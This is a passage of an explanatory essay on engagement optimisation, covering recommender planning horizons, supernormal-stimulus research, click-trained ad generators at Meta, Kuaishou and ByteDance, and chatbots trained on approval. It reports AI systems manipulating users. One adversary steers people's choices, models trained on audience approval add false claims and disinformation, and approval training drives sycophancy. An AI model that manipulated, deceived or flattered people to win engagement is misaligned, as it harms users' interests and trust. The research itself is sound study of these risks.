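Making every recommender myopic would rule out slow strategies, but not influence that increases engagement immediately. Clickbait raises clicks today and erodes trust later, and a system needs a longer horizon to account for that loss of trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They also prove, for a simple class of cases, that a system with a long enough horizon will change the user whenever the changed user yields more reward on average than the unchanged one could. Lengthening the horizon can therefore remove one kind of manipulation and introduce another.

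### How far ahead deployed recommenders look

Companies have used reinforcement learning in live feeds for years, mostly with modest results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews YouTube's system, which learned from logs of what an earlier system had shown, and reports effects on watch time of less than 1% in live tests. Those tests measured individual components, not a replacement of the whole recommender. The method also can't learn the value of a video that the earlier system never showed.

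*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) comes closer to the case critics worry about. It describes a deployed system that learned to minimise the time until users came back, and reports consistent gains in retention and daily users.

More recent systems vary in how far they look ahead. In *RecoMind*, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested a video recommender on 40 million users of the image-sharing site Pinterest. The number of videos watched for at least ten seconds was 15.8% higher, and the number saved 3.7% higher, than with a system that ranked videos only by the predicted chance of a save. The gain might be smaller against a feed that combines many predictions. They write that reinforcement learning, the method they used, "remains scarce" at this scale because the number of possible items is enormous and rebuilding existing software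 is costly and risky.

RecoMind plans only to the end of a session, with a γ of 0.75. In the earlier example with items A and B, changing a user would then be worthwhile only if it took at most two showings, since 0.75² is 0.56 and 0.75³ is 0.42. The system also learns from a simulator built from the existing prediction model, so it can discover only the effects on users that the simulator reproduces. It almost certainly couldn't learn to change someone's politics gradually over several months.

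*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system trained at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou to raise the long-term value of each relationship between a viewer and a creator. The system earns reward when the viewer clicks, watches properly, follows the creator or sends a gift, which brings in revenue. It also counts the viewer's next contact with the same creator, even if that comes much later. Li, Gao and colleagues report that the system increased both user satisfaction and the platform's profits in live tests. Its stated aim is to strengthen "mutual stickiness", so the change in the viewer is the system's purpose rather than a side effect. Sales figures can't show whether viewers regret the gifts.

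The same work shows how hard it is to learn slow effects. The company can't store every viewer's full history with every creator, and its engineers could link one interaction to the next in only 47% of cases. They trained another model to fill in the missing steps. Gifts occurred in about 0.01% of examples, so the system had to rely on clicks and views to learn what leads to a gift.

Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* that return visits to Pinterest are rare, arrive late and are hard to credit to any one recommendation. Pinterest's engineers have largely avoided this problem by choosing substitutes for retention. They studied people who seldom used the site and examined what the roughly 4% who became regular users had done beforehand. Saving images and exploring long chains of related ones,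 which the engineers call a "rabbit hole", were among the best predictors. They then trained the ordinary ranking models, without reinforcement learning, to favour items likely to lead to such behaviour.

The engineers also reward the recommender for getting users interested in something new, by doubling the weight of training examples in which a person engaged with an item unlike anything in their established interests. In a live test, the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of content rose by 0.18%, and time spent rose by 0.15%. The feed may have uncovered some of these interests rather than created them. Someone who saves pictures of pottery may have liked pottery all along, and the logs would look the same either way. Still, engineers can clearly reward a shift in interests directly, without relying on the software to learn that such shifts increase engagement.

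This makes the short horizons of deployed systems less reassuring. When engineers find which behaviours precede months of regular use and reward those behaviours, they do the long-range planning themselves, and a system that optimises only a few minutes ahead can carry it out. This planning is also easier to inspect, because the engineers have written down what they are rewarding. But they select the behaviours by correlation, and the people who explore long chains of images may be the ones who would have come back anyway.

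Changes to a recommender can have slow effects that its engineers don't expect. Pinterest first penalised any item that users opened and left within a second, and overall results on its home feed improved. Longer measurement showed that retention was getting worse among less frequent users, so the company set a lower threshold for them. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports another Pinterest test, which followed about 12 million users in each group for two months. A ranking trained to bring people back to images they had saved increased clicks on those images by about 1%. Tests of this size can detect small changes in behaviour over months, so a company could also use them to look for changes in users' interests.

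Real users may also be harder to steer than simulated ones. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) uses a mathematical model of someone who opposes a policy and keeps seeing articles in favour of it. If this person always clicks, their opinion settles between their original view and the one the feed presents. If they notice their opinion shifting and gradually use the feed less, they can prevent the drift. Most simulations of manipulation leave out this resistance, though it protects only people who realise that their views are changing.

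A company could measure much of this directly by giving one group a long-horizon recommender and another a myopic one for several months, comparing how their interests changed, and asking people whether they welcomed the changes. Pinterest's tests of RecoMind and of the new retention rewards tracked many metrics across millions of users, but these counted saves, sessions and minutes, and Pinterest did not ask users whether they welcomed any changes in their interests.

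## Stimuli designed to exceed natural ones

A recommender can only choose among existing items. Software that generates content can make new ones, so it could in principle search for an image or sentence that people respond to more strongly than anything they would otherwise encounter. Biologists have known for decades of a similar effect in animals, which can respond more strongly to an artificial stimulus than to the natural one it imitates. They call this a supernormal stimulus, and the classic examples come from seabirds.

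### Gull chicks and giant eggs

Herring gulls have a yellow beak with a red patch on the lower half, and their chicks peck at the patch when they beg for food. In 1950 the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck reported that chicks pecked even faster at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes at the end, though the rod looks nothing like a gull to a human eye.

Tinbergen was right that gull chicks prefer red spots on the beak, but his most famous gull experiment didn't show it. In 1947 he tested model beaks with spots of different colours, and the chicks pecked at black more than at red. His later accounts made the result tidier. In an abstract that Machteld (2013) reprints, the biologist Carel ten Cate describes them as "more and more detached from the original data". In *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues repeated the experiment. According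 to a news report reproduced in *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, chicks again favoured black under the original design, perhaps because they had tired of the colour they saw most. They favoured red when the researchers showed every colour equally often.

Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, studied eggs in the 1950s and 1960s. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* describes how he decorated about 200 fake eggs with different patterns, made others that were square, glass or gigantic, and put them in place of real ones in a gull colony on the island of Terschelling. The gulls responded to shape and size but took little notice of colour or dots. In textbook accounts, a bird will often try to sit on an egg far larger than its own.

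An artificial stimulus can be more effective than the natural one even without exaggerating it. Adult Arctic terns have a plain red beak in the breeding season, when chicks hatch, and a black-tipped one in winter. Yet in *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna Macrura*, Quine and Cullen (1964) found that chicks pecked more at a model with a black tip than at a plain red one.

Other exaggerated signals fail. Cuckoo chicks grow up in other birds' nests, and biologists have suggested that their begging calls work as a supernormal stimulus on the foster parents. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports an experiment in which researchers played such calls to barn swallows. The parents didn't bring more food, and the males brought less.

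### Why a response can overshoot

Natural selection can shape responses only to things that animals encounter. Suppose a gull's eggs are never longer than 8 centimetres and the longest ones hatch best. One bird always prefers the longest egg, and another prefers the egg closest to 8 centimetres. The two birds make the same choice in every natural nest, so selection can't favour either. They choose differently only when a biologist adds a 20-centimetre egg. If gulls happened to evolve the simpler rule, "prefer the longest", selection would not have set an upper limit on the preference.

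This argument leaves open which responses overshoot and by how much. The overshoot must have some limit, since neurons have a maximum firing rate. Even the red rod's effect has no agreed explanation. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod matched the angle at which a newly hatched chick, crouching in the nest, first sees the parent's bill. Later experiments gave this idea little support. They produced some evidence that chicks have an inborn preference for food that is red, thin or striped with white, but couldn't rule out another explanation.

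### Fitting a model and searching it

Tinbergen and Baerends had to guess which models to build. Researchers now leave much of the guessing to software, usually in four steps:

1. They record how a subject responds to a large set of ordinary stimuli, such as photographs.
2. They fit a model that predicts the response. Typically a neural network trained for some other task converts each stimulus x into a list of features, φ(x), and a regression finds the weights w that best fit the recordings, so that the predicted response is w · φ(x).
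3. They search for the x with the highest predicted response. The software may rank millions of existing items, or it may start from one image and keep making changes that raise the prediction.
4. They show the winners to a living subject, ideally alongside the strongest natural stimuli, and measure what happens.

If an optimised stimulus is not tested on a living subject, the result may reflect only the model's errors, because a search for the highest prediction also finds inputs for which the prediction is too high. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), an optimised image raised the predicted response of the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that responds strongly to faces, to about four times the prediction for a photograph of a face. The actual response of a person in a scanner might be quite different.

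Studies of images altered to fool image-recognition software give reason for caution about how strongly optimised stimuli affect people. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that such changes can alter what people see but mislead machines far more. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people's agreement with the machines fell to near chance once the experiments controlled for details such as which images and answer options were used.

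### Images that drive monkey neurons

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, applied the method to live monkeys. They used a neural-network model of the visual system to synthesise images for chosen recording sites in V4, an intermediate visual area of the brain. The images pushed activity at those sites above naturally occurring levels. The researchers could also control the sites in a population somewhat independently, so the images weren't just brighter or busier pictures that excited every site at once.

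Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, scored images by how much they made a neuron fire, instead of using a predictive model. A monkey looked at a fixed point while 40 synthetic images appeared for a tenth of a second each. A computer kept the ten images that had produced the most firing and made 30 new ones by mixing and mutating the codes used to generate all 40, favouring the codes whose images had produced more firing. It repeated this for up to 250 generations over one to three hours.

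In 45 of 46 such experiments, on six monkeys, the neurons' response to the synthetic images changed significantly, almost always upwards. The average gain per animal ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second. The strongest response to a synthetic image was significantly higher than the strongest response to a natural one in 24 of the 46 experiments, and significantly lower in one. At one of the few sites where natural images did better, the neurons responded slightly more strongly to photographs of a person who looked after the animals every day, dressed in the laboratory's mask and gown.

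These are the clearest modern examples of supernormal stimuli, though "stronger than natural" here means stronger than the natural images the researchers tried. They tried 2,550 pictures for two sites that they examined closely, and a larger collection might have contained a stronger one. Ponce and colleagues could run a much more demanding test on an artificial network, where most of the evolved images produced stronger responses than any of more than 1.4 million pictures.

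### Sentences and images for the human brain

Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, applied the method to reading. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in a brain scanner. The researchers then fitted a model that used the internal activity of the language model GPT2-XL to predict the response of the language network, a set of brain regions that process language. On sentences that the fitted model hadn't seen, its predictions correlated at 0.38 with the measured responses. Noise in the recordings limited any model to a correlation of about 0.56.

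The model then ranked about 1.8 million existing sentences by predicted response. The researchers showed three new people the 250 highest-ranked and 250 lowest-ranked sentences, mixed in with the original 1,000. The high-ranking "drive" sentences produced a response 85.7% above that to the original sentences, and the low-ranking "suppress" sentences produced a response 97.5% below it. When four other people read the sentences grouped by type, the differences shrank to 12.9% and 56.6%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how the sentences are presented.

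One drive sentence was "Turin loves me not, nor will," and a typical suppress sentence was "We were sitting on the couch." The language network responded most to surprising, ungrammatical or implausible text, apparently because it took more work to read. The researchers also used software to rewrite random sentences to raise the predicted response. In two people, the rewritten sentences raised the measured response by 57%, less than the sentences picked from existing text did. Many of the rewritten sentences were little more than lists of words.

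Synthetic images designed to activate particular human brain regions have had similar success, but the evidence that they outdo natural images is weaker. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) tested such images on four people. In four of five regions, images made for that region activated it more than images made for other regions did. This shows that the targeting worked, but natural photographs might have activated the regions just as strongly.

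Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroVolve*, made the more demanding comparison, between generated images and the strongest natural photographs. Their software took photographs with a predicted response near zero in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and turned them into images with a high predicted response. Most of these images showed faces with strong expressions, open mouths and visible teeth. Six new people saw 65 of the generated images, the 65 starting photographs and the 65 photographs with the highest predicted response out of 72,000. The generated images activated the amygdala significantly more than the starting photographs did, but their effect did not differ significantly from that of the top 65 photographs (p = 0.870).

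With six people, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage. The researchers also stopped each search a little early to keep the images varied, which may have weakened their effect. Even so, the best photographs came from a collection of everyday scenes, which is surely tamer than a social media feed.

Two other experiments come closer to what a media company would care about. In *MindPilot*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) had software refine images using people's ratings of their emotional response, and they present the test as support for their method. But people may adjust such ratings to please the experimenters, and they don't necessarily want to keep looking at a picture that makes them feel good. *Unforgettable Lessons from Forgettable Images* (2024) trained an image generator to redraw teapots so that people would remember them better, and suggests advertising as one use.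 The new teapots scored higher, but the scores were a model's predictions of memorability, not measurements of people's memory.

### An adversary that learned to steer choices

Feeds record clicks rather than brain activity, so the most relevant of these experiments may be one that didn't measure the brain. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained software to steer people in simple games. In one game, a player repeatedly chose between two squares and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the software set which squares would pay. It was trained to make the player favour one side, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each.

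The researchers fitted a neural network to the choices of 484 people who had played without the adversary. They then used reinforcement learning to train the adversary against this simulated player, and tested it on 157 new people. The new players chose the target side 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

In simulations, the adversary worked mainly by timing. It assigned rewards to the unwanted side when the player was unlikely to choose it, so most of them went unseen. On the target side, it gave rewards steadily at first and then only occasionally, which saved rewards for later while the player kept choosing that side. The adversary trained on human choices got the simulated human player to choose the target side 76.4% of the time, compared with only 58.1% for one trained on a standard learning algorithm.

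The method also worked in two other games. In a test of self-restraint, people had to press a key for a common shape and hold back for a rare one. The adversary rearranged the order of the shapes, which raised the average number of errors over 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7. In the other game, people invested money with the software, which controlled how much they got back. Software trained to maximise its own earnings began with generous repayments to gain trust and then sharply cut them. When the researchers trained it to equalise earnings instead, it narrowed the gap between the players.

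People played these games for pennies, and the adversary controlled nearly everything they could learn about the game. A feed has much less control, since its users can look elsewhere or put the phone down. But the most exciting stimulus the adversary could offer was a smiley face, so its success suggests that a system can steer people by the order and timing of ordinary stimuli, without supernormal ones.

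### Are addictive media superstimuli?

Critics often call short videos, junk food and pornography "superstimuli", by analogy with the giant egg. Researchers have used search to find stimuli that make individual neurons in monkeys respond more strongly than natural stimuli do. The further claim, that search can find media people want so strongly that they struggle to stop, is still conjecture, and none of the experiments above measured whether anyone wanted to see more.

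A strong neural response to a stimulus is poor evidence that a person wants it, or even likes it. Among Tuckute and colleagues' 1,000 original sentences, the language network responded slightly less to those that people rated as more positive, and its response had almost no relation to how exciting they were. Ponce, quoted in *Nightmare Images Created by Monkey Brains Solve a Mystery*, said that videos made with his type of image generator gave him "a certain kind of creepy overstimulation". Liking and wanting can also occur without each other, as when someone finishes a bag of stale crisps, and a scan of the visual cortex measures neither.

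For some features, people seem to like images best when they resemble nature. *Processing Bias* (2019) reviews studies in which people preferred pictures whose fractal dimension, a measure of how detail repeats at different scales, matched that of an average natural landscape. In another study, people found abstract patterns more unpleasant when the visual system would need more neurons active at once to represent them. Strengthening the features that excite neurons could therefore make an image less pleasant. These findings are weaker evidence about video, which can hold people's attention through jokes, suspense or gossip even when it looks ordinary.

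Responses may also fade with repetition, as the gull chicks' interest in the most common colour probably did. In Ponce and colleagues' experiments, the response to the unchanging reference images stayed stable or fell slightly, while the response to the evolving images kept rising. A feed is more like the evolving images, because every item is new. But each monkey's session lasted three hours at most, so the experiments didn't test whether a person would tire of a whole style of video after a month.

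People also differ in what they respond to most strongly. When Chen and colleagues fitted separate models to eight people's brain data, the images they generated for the face area featured young children for two people, adult faces with bright graphics for another, and groups of adults for a fourth. These differences come from the models' predictions, though Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which images tailored to one person activated some brain regions more than images made for people in general. Such differences make a universally irresistible video unlikely and give an advantage to any system that learns about each user individually.

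The best argument for taking superstimuli seriously rests on behaviour, not neural activity. A company that wants people to return can measure whether they do and optimise for that, just as Dezfouli and colleagues optimised for choices. A content generator trained on clicks would use the same method, so the objection that brain activity isn't wanting would not apply. People did not evolve with an unlimited supply of new faces and quarrels, so there is no reason to assume that their interest in them has a safe upper limit.

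However, a short video has no obvious natural counterpart equivalent to the gull's egg. The counterpart could be gossip with a neighbour, a television programme or a good book, and whether the video counts as supernormal depends on which is chosen. People also overuse media that nobody built by this kind of search. Superstimuli could explain the finding that people will pay for limits on their own app use, but ordinary temptation that is always within reach could explain it equally well.

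A generator would also have to compete with the videos that feeds already find. If the appeal of videos to one viewer followed a bell curve, the best of 1,000 videos would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million about 4.9. A feed that predicts tastes well can therefore find very appealing videos by selection alone, although each further gain takes many more videos. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' generated images clearly beat ordinary photographs but not the best 65 of 72,000.

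## Generating content from engagement signals

The records of behaviour that train a ranking model can also train a model that generates content. A company has the model make new items and rewards it when people click on them or buy something. If a viewer would love a calm film about repairing accordions and nobody has made one, such a system could in principle supply it.

The use of engagement signals to generate content is most developed in advertising, where every click or purchase has a price and advertisers are used to testing several versions of a message. Companies have reported gains of a few per cent, but some critics expect generated video to hold people's attention for many more hours a day than feeds do now.

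### Ad text trained on clicks

Meta offers advertisers a tool that suggests variations on their ad text. The first version, released in November 2023, used a language model trained to imitate examples of rewritten ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta then trained a model called AdLlama on clicks.

Advertisers had long tested several texts for one ad while keeping the picture and target audience the same. The researchers used records of these tests to pair texts with different click rates, and trained a reward model to score the text with the higher rate above the other. They then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write ad text that scored highly, subtracting penalties from the score for length and for moving too far from the original model.

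In early 2024 Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an imitation model for ten weeks. The click rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% of views compared with 3.1%. The estimate is imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95% range from 0.7% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations. This may explain some of the extra clicks, because Meta's delivery system favours the best-performing variation and had more to choose from.

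Advertisers still controlled what ran, since they could edit or ignore the suggestions, and they could use at most five texts per ad. AdLlama was trained on one batch of old records, not on responses to its own ads. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding those responses back into training so that the model could find styles of advertising that nobody had tried.

### From a viewer's tastes to a finished video

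The short-video company Kuaishou has gone further and connected a recommender directly to a system that makes video advertisements. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which works in four stages.

The system first converts existing videos into codes. A model describes each video twice, once for its content, such as objects and topics, and once for its style, such as rhythm and atmosphere. Software then turns each description into a short series of codes, each chosen from 8,192 possibilities. The first code gives a rough description and the later ones refine it. Because content and style have separate codes, the system can request a familiar subject in a different style.

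A second model then predicts, one at a time, which codes a user will want next. It uses the user's profile, including age, gender, region and device, and their history of clicks, viewing and purchases. Other recommenders use predicted codes to look up an existing video, but Kuaishou's can use them to generate a new one.

Next, a third model turns the codes and a product's details into a shot-by-shot script with scenes, camera movements and pacing. It learned by imitating scripts that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for existing videos.

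Finally, three software agents produce the video. One plans the pictures, another plans the speech and music, and the last adds subtitles, effects and a prompt to buy. All three run on the same language model and use ready-made video and audio generators. They can correct mismatches, but only twice, to save time. In the paper's example, the user is a woman aged 25 to 34 interested in baby care and bargains, and the video advertises a product that suits those interests.

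Kuaishou trains the system with a reward that has this form:

reward = user response − λ₁ × (shortfall in quality) − λ₂ × (shortfall in match to interests)

User response combines real clicks, likes, saves and purchases with predictions from Kuaishou's ranking models, because real responses are too rare and slow to train on alone. A shortfall is the amount by which a video misses a minimum standard, or zero if the video meets it. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ rise when too many videos fall short.

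In an invented example, one video scores 0.8 for user response but misses the quality standard by 0.1, while another scores 0.7 and meets both standards. If λ₁ is 0.5, the first video's total is 0.75, which is higher than the second's 0.7. If λ₁ is 2, the first video's total falls to 0.6, and the second ranks higher. If both videos meet the standards, their ranking depends only on user response.

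"Quality" here covers how the video looks, how well the sound fits and how well the effects work. "Match to interests" is how similar the script or video is to the predicted codes it was made from. Neither constraint measures whether the advertisement was accurate or whether the viewer was glad to have seen it.

### How personal the videos are

Predicting a user's codes takes about a tenth of a second, but making a video takes about three minutes, which is too long for someone scrolling through a feed to wait. Kuaishou therefore makes the videos in the background and stores them by code. If a stored video matches the user's predicted content and style, the system shows it. If only the content matches, the system shows that video and schedules one in the missing style. If nothing matches, the system shows the video with the nearest codes and queues one with the predicted codes.

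The videos therefore fit a combination of tastes that many people may share, and everyone with the same predicted codes can get the same video. Someone with an unusual combination sees an approximation, and the new video for that combination is available only to whoever needs those codes later.

Kuaishou has more than 400 million daily users, but it has deployed the system only in advertising. Cheng and colleagues compared several versions in live A/B tests:

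| System | Ad revenue compared with older recommender |
|---|---|
| Recommender that predicts codes | +3.53% |
| Same, with separate content and style codes | +4.46% |
| Full system, with generated videos and reward training | +5.46% |

The paper's main result is that the full system earned 1.87% more than the recommender that predicts codes, which was already a strong baseline. Better codes alone raised revenue by 0.90%, with the system still choosing among existing videos. Generation and reward training together added only about 0.96% more, so the paper's figures don't support its claim that the gain came from generated video.

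A 1% gain is worth a lot to a company of this size, but the paper gives no margin of error, and the test measured revenue, not viewing time or satisfaction. The test is good evidence that a generator can work at this scale, but it does little to show that the videos are unusually hard to resist.

### Separating good advertisements from lucky ones

Training a generator on clicks requires separating the effect of its content from other causes. An advertisement may do well because the platform showed it to keen shoppers or on a payday. *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, tried to remove such differences in audience and timing.

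ByteDance's system plans an advertisement by choosing from more than a dozen strategies, such as replacing the music, recutting the seller's own clips or adapting the storyline of a successful video. For training, the company set aside some of its traffic and showed users videos at random from a set of 12 generated for the same product, until each had at least 1,000 views. It then paired the videos with the highest and lowest click rates as training data, collecting a million pairs in a month.

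Randomisation makes the comparison fair, but click counts still vary by chance. If 3% of viewers click, a video with 1,000 views gets about 30 clicks, give or take 5. Among 12 equally good videos, chance alone would typically give the top one about 39 clicks and the bottom one about 21. This may be one reason ByteDance's reward model identified the winner only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model also had no information about the viewers' past behaviour, which production systems use to predict clicks.

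ByteDance trained another model on human judgements of quality, partly to catch clickbait and visual faults. This model's choices matched those of human judges on 69.5% of pairs but identified the video with more clicks on only 53.3%. So the qualities people approved of in an advertisement were only weakly related to how many clicks it got, at least among videos the system had already made to a reasonable standard.

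Bu and colleagues then trained the planner on different rewards and compared its videos with those it had made before:

| Reward used in training | Wins on predicted clicks | Wins on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 61.0% | 51.7% |
| Quality only | 50.8% | 60.2% |
| Both | 60.5% | 55.9% |

Adding quality to the reward barely reduced predicted clicks. These figures probably overstate the benefit of training, since the same models provided the rewards and scored the results. In live tests on TikTok, training on both rewards raised the click rate by 2.72% and the share of clicks that led to a purchase or other desired action by 2.63%.

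### Practising on simulated people

Kang and Yoganarasimhan (2025) argue in *TextBO* that testing is now the bottleneck in advertising. Software can write an ad in minutes, but finding out whether it works takes days or weeks. To reliably detect a rise in click rate from 3.1% to 3.3%, an advertiser would have to show each version of a single ad about 120,000 times.

Language models can act as a stand-in audience. Kang and Yoganarasimhan's method keeps a summary of what has worked, proposes several edits to an ad, predicts which edit will do best and tests only that one. It beat two rival methods in eight advertising scenarios, but the customers in these tests were simulated.

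Researchers can also use simulated audiences to study what a model learns when it is trained to please them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about news stories. For each task, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different biographies chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version that most of them preferred. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's comments.

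Both models became more popular with the audience, but various faults also became more common, despite instructions to write truthfully. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing, a trained model raised the death toll from 78 to 80.

The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts. After training, they won 57.5% of comparisons with the untrained model's posts, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. El and Zou present this as a 188.6% increase, which is correct but sounds more dramatic than about 3 extra posts in every 100. In Llama's posts, disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, the only exception to the increases among ten combinations of model and fault.

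The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, sex, education and income, without biographies, populist rhetoric and misleading sales claims still increased. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Some of these faults therefore seem to come from the tastes of a particular audience rather than from competition itself.

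In one test, real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the result with simulated customers. The gain in appeal therefore carried over to people, but the test does not show that false claims produced it. El and Zou note that real customers may know enough to reject an invented detail.

In the study, tuning gave Llama an advantage over an untuned rival, but two differently tuned versions of it almost drew when they competed on sales pitches, 50.5% to 49.5%. Both versions misrepresented products slightly more often than the original model did. If every seller tunes a model in this way, they could all end up with about the same share of sales as before and somewhat less honest advertisements. Refunds and bad reviews might discourage this, but the simulation didn't include them.

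### Whether the most engaging item is still a good one

Generators make it easy to produce thousands of candidate items and keep the most engaging. Whether this helps or harms viewers depends on how engagement relates to endorsed value, which is how much people would value an item on reflection.

Suppose that engagement and endorsed value both follow a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the correlation between them is 0.3. An item with an engagement score of e then has an expected value of 0.3 × e. The middle columns of this table show what happens when a company keeps the most engaging of n items:

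| Items to choose from | Engagement of the winner | Its value if the correlation holds | Its value if the relationship reverses above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 | −0.96 |

If the correlation holds, selecting from more items still benefits viewers modestly, even though the correlation is weak. Choosing the best of 10,000 items by value itself would give an expected value 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, and choosing by engagement loses 70% of that benefit. The item chosen by engagement is still better than a random item on average, and the chance that it is worse than average falls from about 22% with 100 items to 11% with 10,000.

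The last column assumes instead that each extra point of engagement above 3 lowers value by one point. The benefit almost disappears by 10,000 items, and at a million the winner is much worse than a random item. Only about one item in 740 scores above 3, so the correlation across all items would still round to 0.30. A researcher who surveyed people about a few hundred ordinary videos would probably not detect this drop in value.

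A reversal like this is plausible when both quality and tricks raise engagement, as in Immorlica and colleagues' model of clickbait. Clearer description stops making an advertisement more attractive once the reader understands the product, but more exaggeration can still do so. Among ordinary advertisements, the more attractive ones may mostly be for better products, but the most attractive of a million could be the one with the biggest lie.

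*Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) gives an invented example of a food court chatbot whose recommendations restaurants pay to influence. With a little influence, the chatbot answers a request for spicy food by mentioning two suitable restaurants, which helps the diner. At maximum influence, it calls one of them the best choice and warns that the diner will regret skipping it, which the diner finds irritating. The paper proposes choosing the level of influence that maximises the combined value to advertisers and users, although a language model has to estimate the value to each group.

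A generator could also weaken the correlation between engagement and quality at every level of engagement. In human-made videos, the correlation partly reflects the effort of the people who made them, since someone who works hard on an opening joke has probably worked hard on the rest of the video too. A generator trained to maximise clicks is not rewarded for making the rest good. A company that measured the correlation on human-made videos would therefore have to measure it again on generated ones.

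For some content, the correlation between engagement and what users value may be negative. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, users preferred the political tweets in a chronological feed to those chosen by the engagement ranking. Where the correlation is negative, even mild selection for engagement gives users content they value less.

The relationship is more likely to hold when the company measures something close to what people endorse, such as purchases they keep. Training on clicks alone left ByteDance's quality score roughly unchanged, so its results show no reversal so far. But ByteDance's standards described a good advertisement, not what viewers would want on reflection, and its training was weak optimisation compared with picking one video from a million.

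The arithmetic also applies to each item separately. Even if the correlation holds and every video in a feed is slightly better, the feed could still keep people watching for longer than they want to.

### AI video feeds and "hyperslop"

Generated video has also moved into entertainment. In autumn 2025, Meta launched Vibes and OpenAI launched Sora, both feeds of short AI-generated videos. Dorn (2025), in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, asked whether TikTok's format could work with so few people involved. "Slop" is a common name for low-effort AI content.

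On both apps, though, users wrote the prompts and a recommender chose which of the resulting videos to show. The recommender was still selecting from existing videos, even if new ones were easy to make. Critics worry more about a closed loop, in which software makes a video, measures the response, adjusts the next one and repeats this indefinitely for each type of viewer. Some call the expected result "hyperslop".

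The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame* predicts that such a loop could raise young people's viewing from about 3 hours a day to 12. It relies on an argument by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that human creators and ranking algorithms together optimise very poorly. A video generator is a neural network, so engineers can calculate how small changes to its settings would alter the video and keep adjusting them towards any goal, including engagement. Karpathy thinks adjusting the prompts alone might be powerful enough.

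The weak point in this argument is that engineers can calculate how a change in the network alters the video, but not how it alters a viewer's response, so they need a model to predict that response. ByteDance's model was right 61% of the time. A generator heavily optimised against such a model will partly learn to exploit its errors, as happens when researchers synthesise images to increase a predicted brain response.

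The shortage of evidence that Kang and Yoganarasimhan describe also limits individual tuning. No single viewer can provide 120,000 responses, so a system has to learn mostly from people with similar histories, as Kuaishou's does. An entertainment feed might learn faster than an advertiser, because watch time carries more information than a click.

None of the deployed systems has really tested Karpathy's idea. Kuaishou and ByteDance trained the software that plans the videos but used ready-made generators to produce the footage, and Meta's system wrote only text. Their results also come from platforms that had already spent years improving their click rates, and from advertisements, which most people would rather skip. The same methods might achieve more with comedy or gossip.

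Small gains could also add up. If every round of training raised clicks by ByteDance's 2.72%, 26 rounds would double them. This assumes that every round works as well as the first, but gains usually shrink as the easy improvements run out. None of these advertising tests measured viewing time, which would have to quadruple to go from 3 hours to 12.

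## Chatbots trained on users' approval

An advertising system like Kuaishou's makes a video in advance and measures people's responses later, whereas a chatbot composes each reply for one person, based on what that person has just said about, for example, a divorce, a debt or a bad day at work. If the developer has trained the chatbot to win approval or keep people talking, that training shapes every reply.

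### How approval becomes a training signal

A chatbot starts as a language model trained to predict text. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company next trains ChatGPT's model to imitate good replies, then uses reinforcement learning to favour replies that score well on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and users' approval. Each signal has a weight, as likes and replies do in a feed's ranking formula.

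Users rate few replies, so a company usually trains a second model to predict their reactions, as Meta did with clicks on ad text. The company can use those predictions as a reward in training, or to choose which of several candidate replies to show the user. It can also release only the versions that do well in A/B tests. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* argues that selecting versions this way is a kind of reinforcement learning, since the company adopts an update only if it improves retention.

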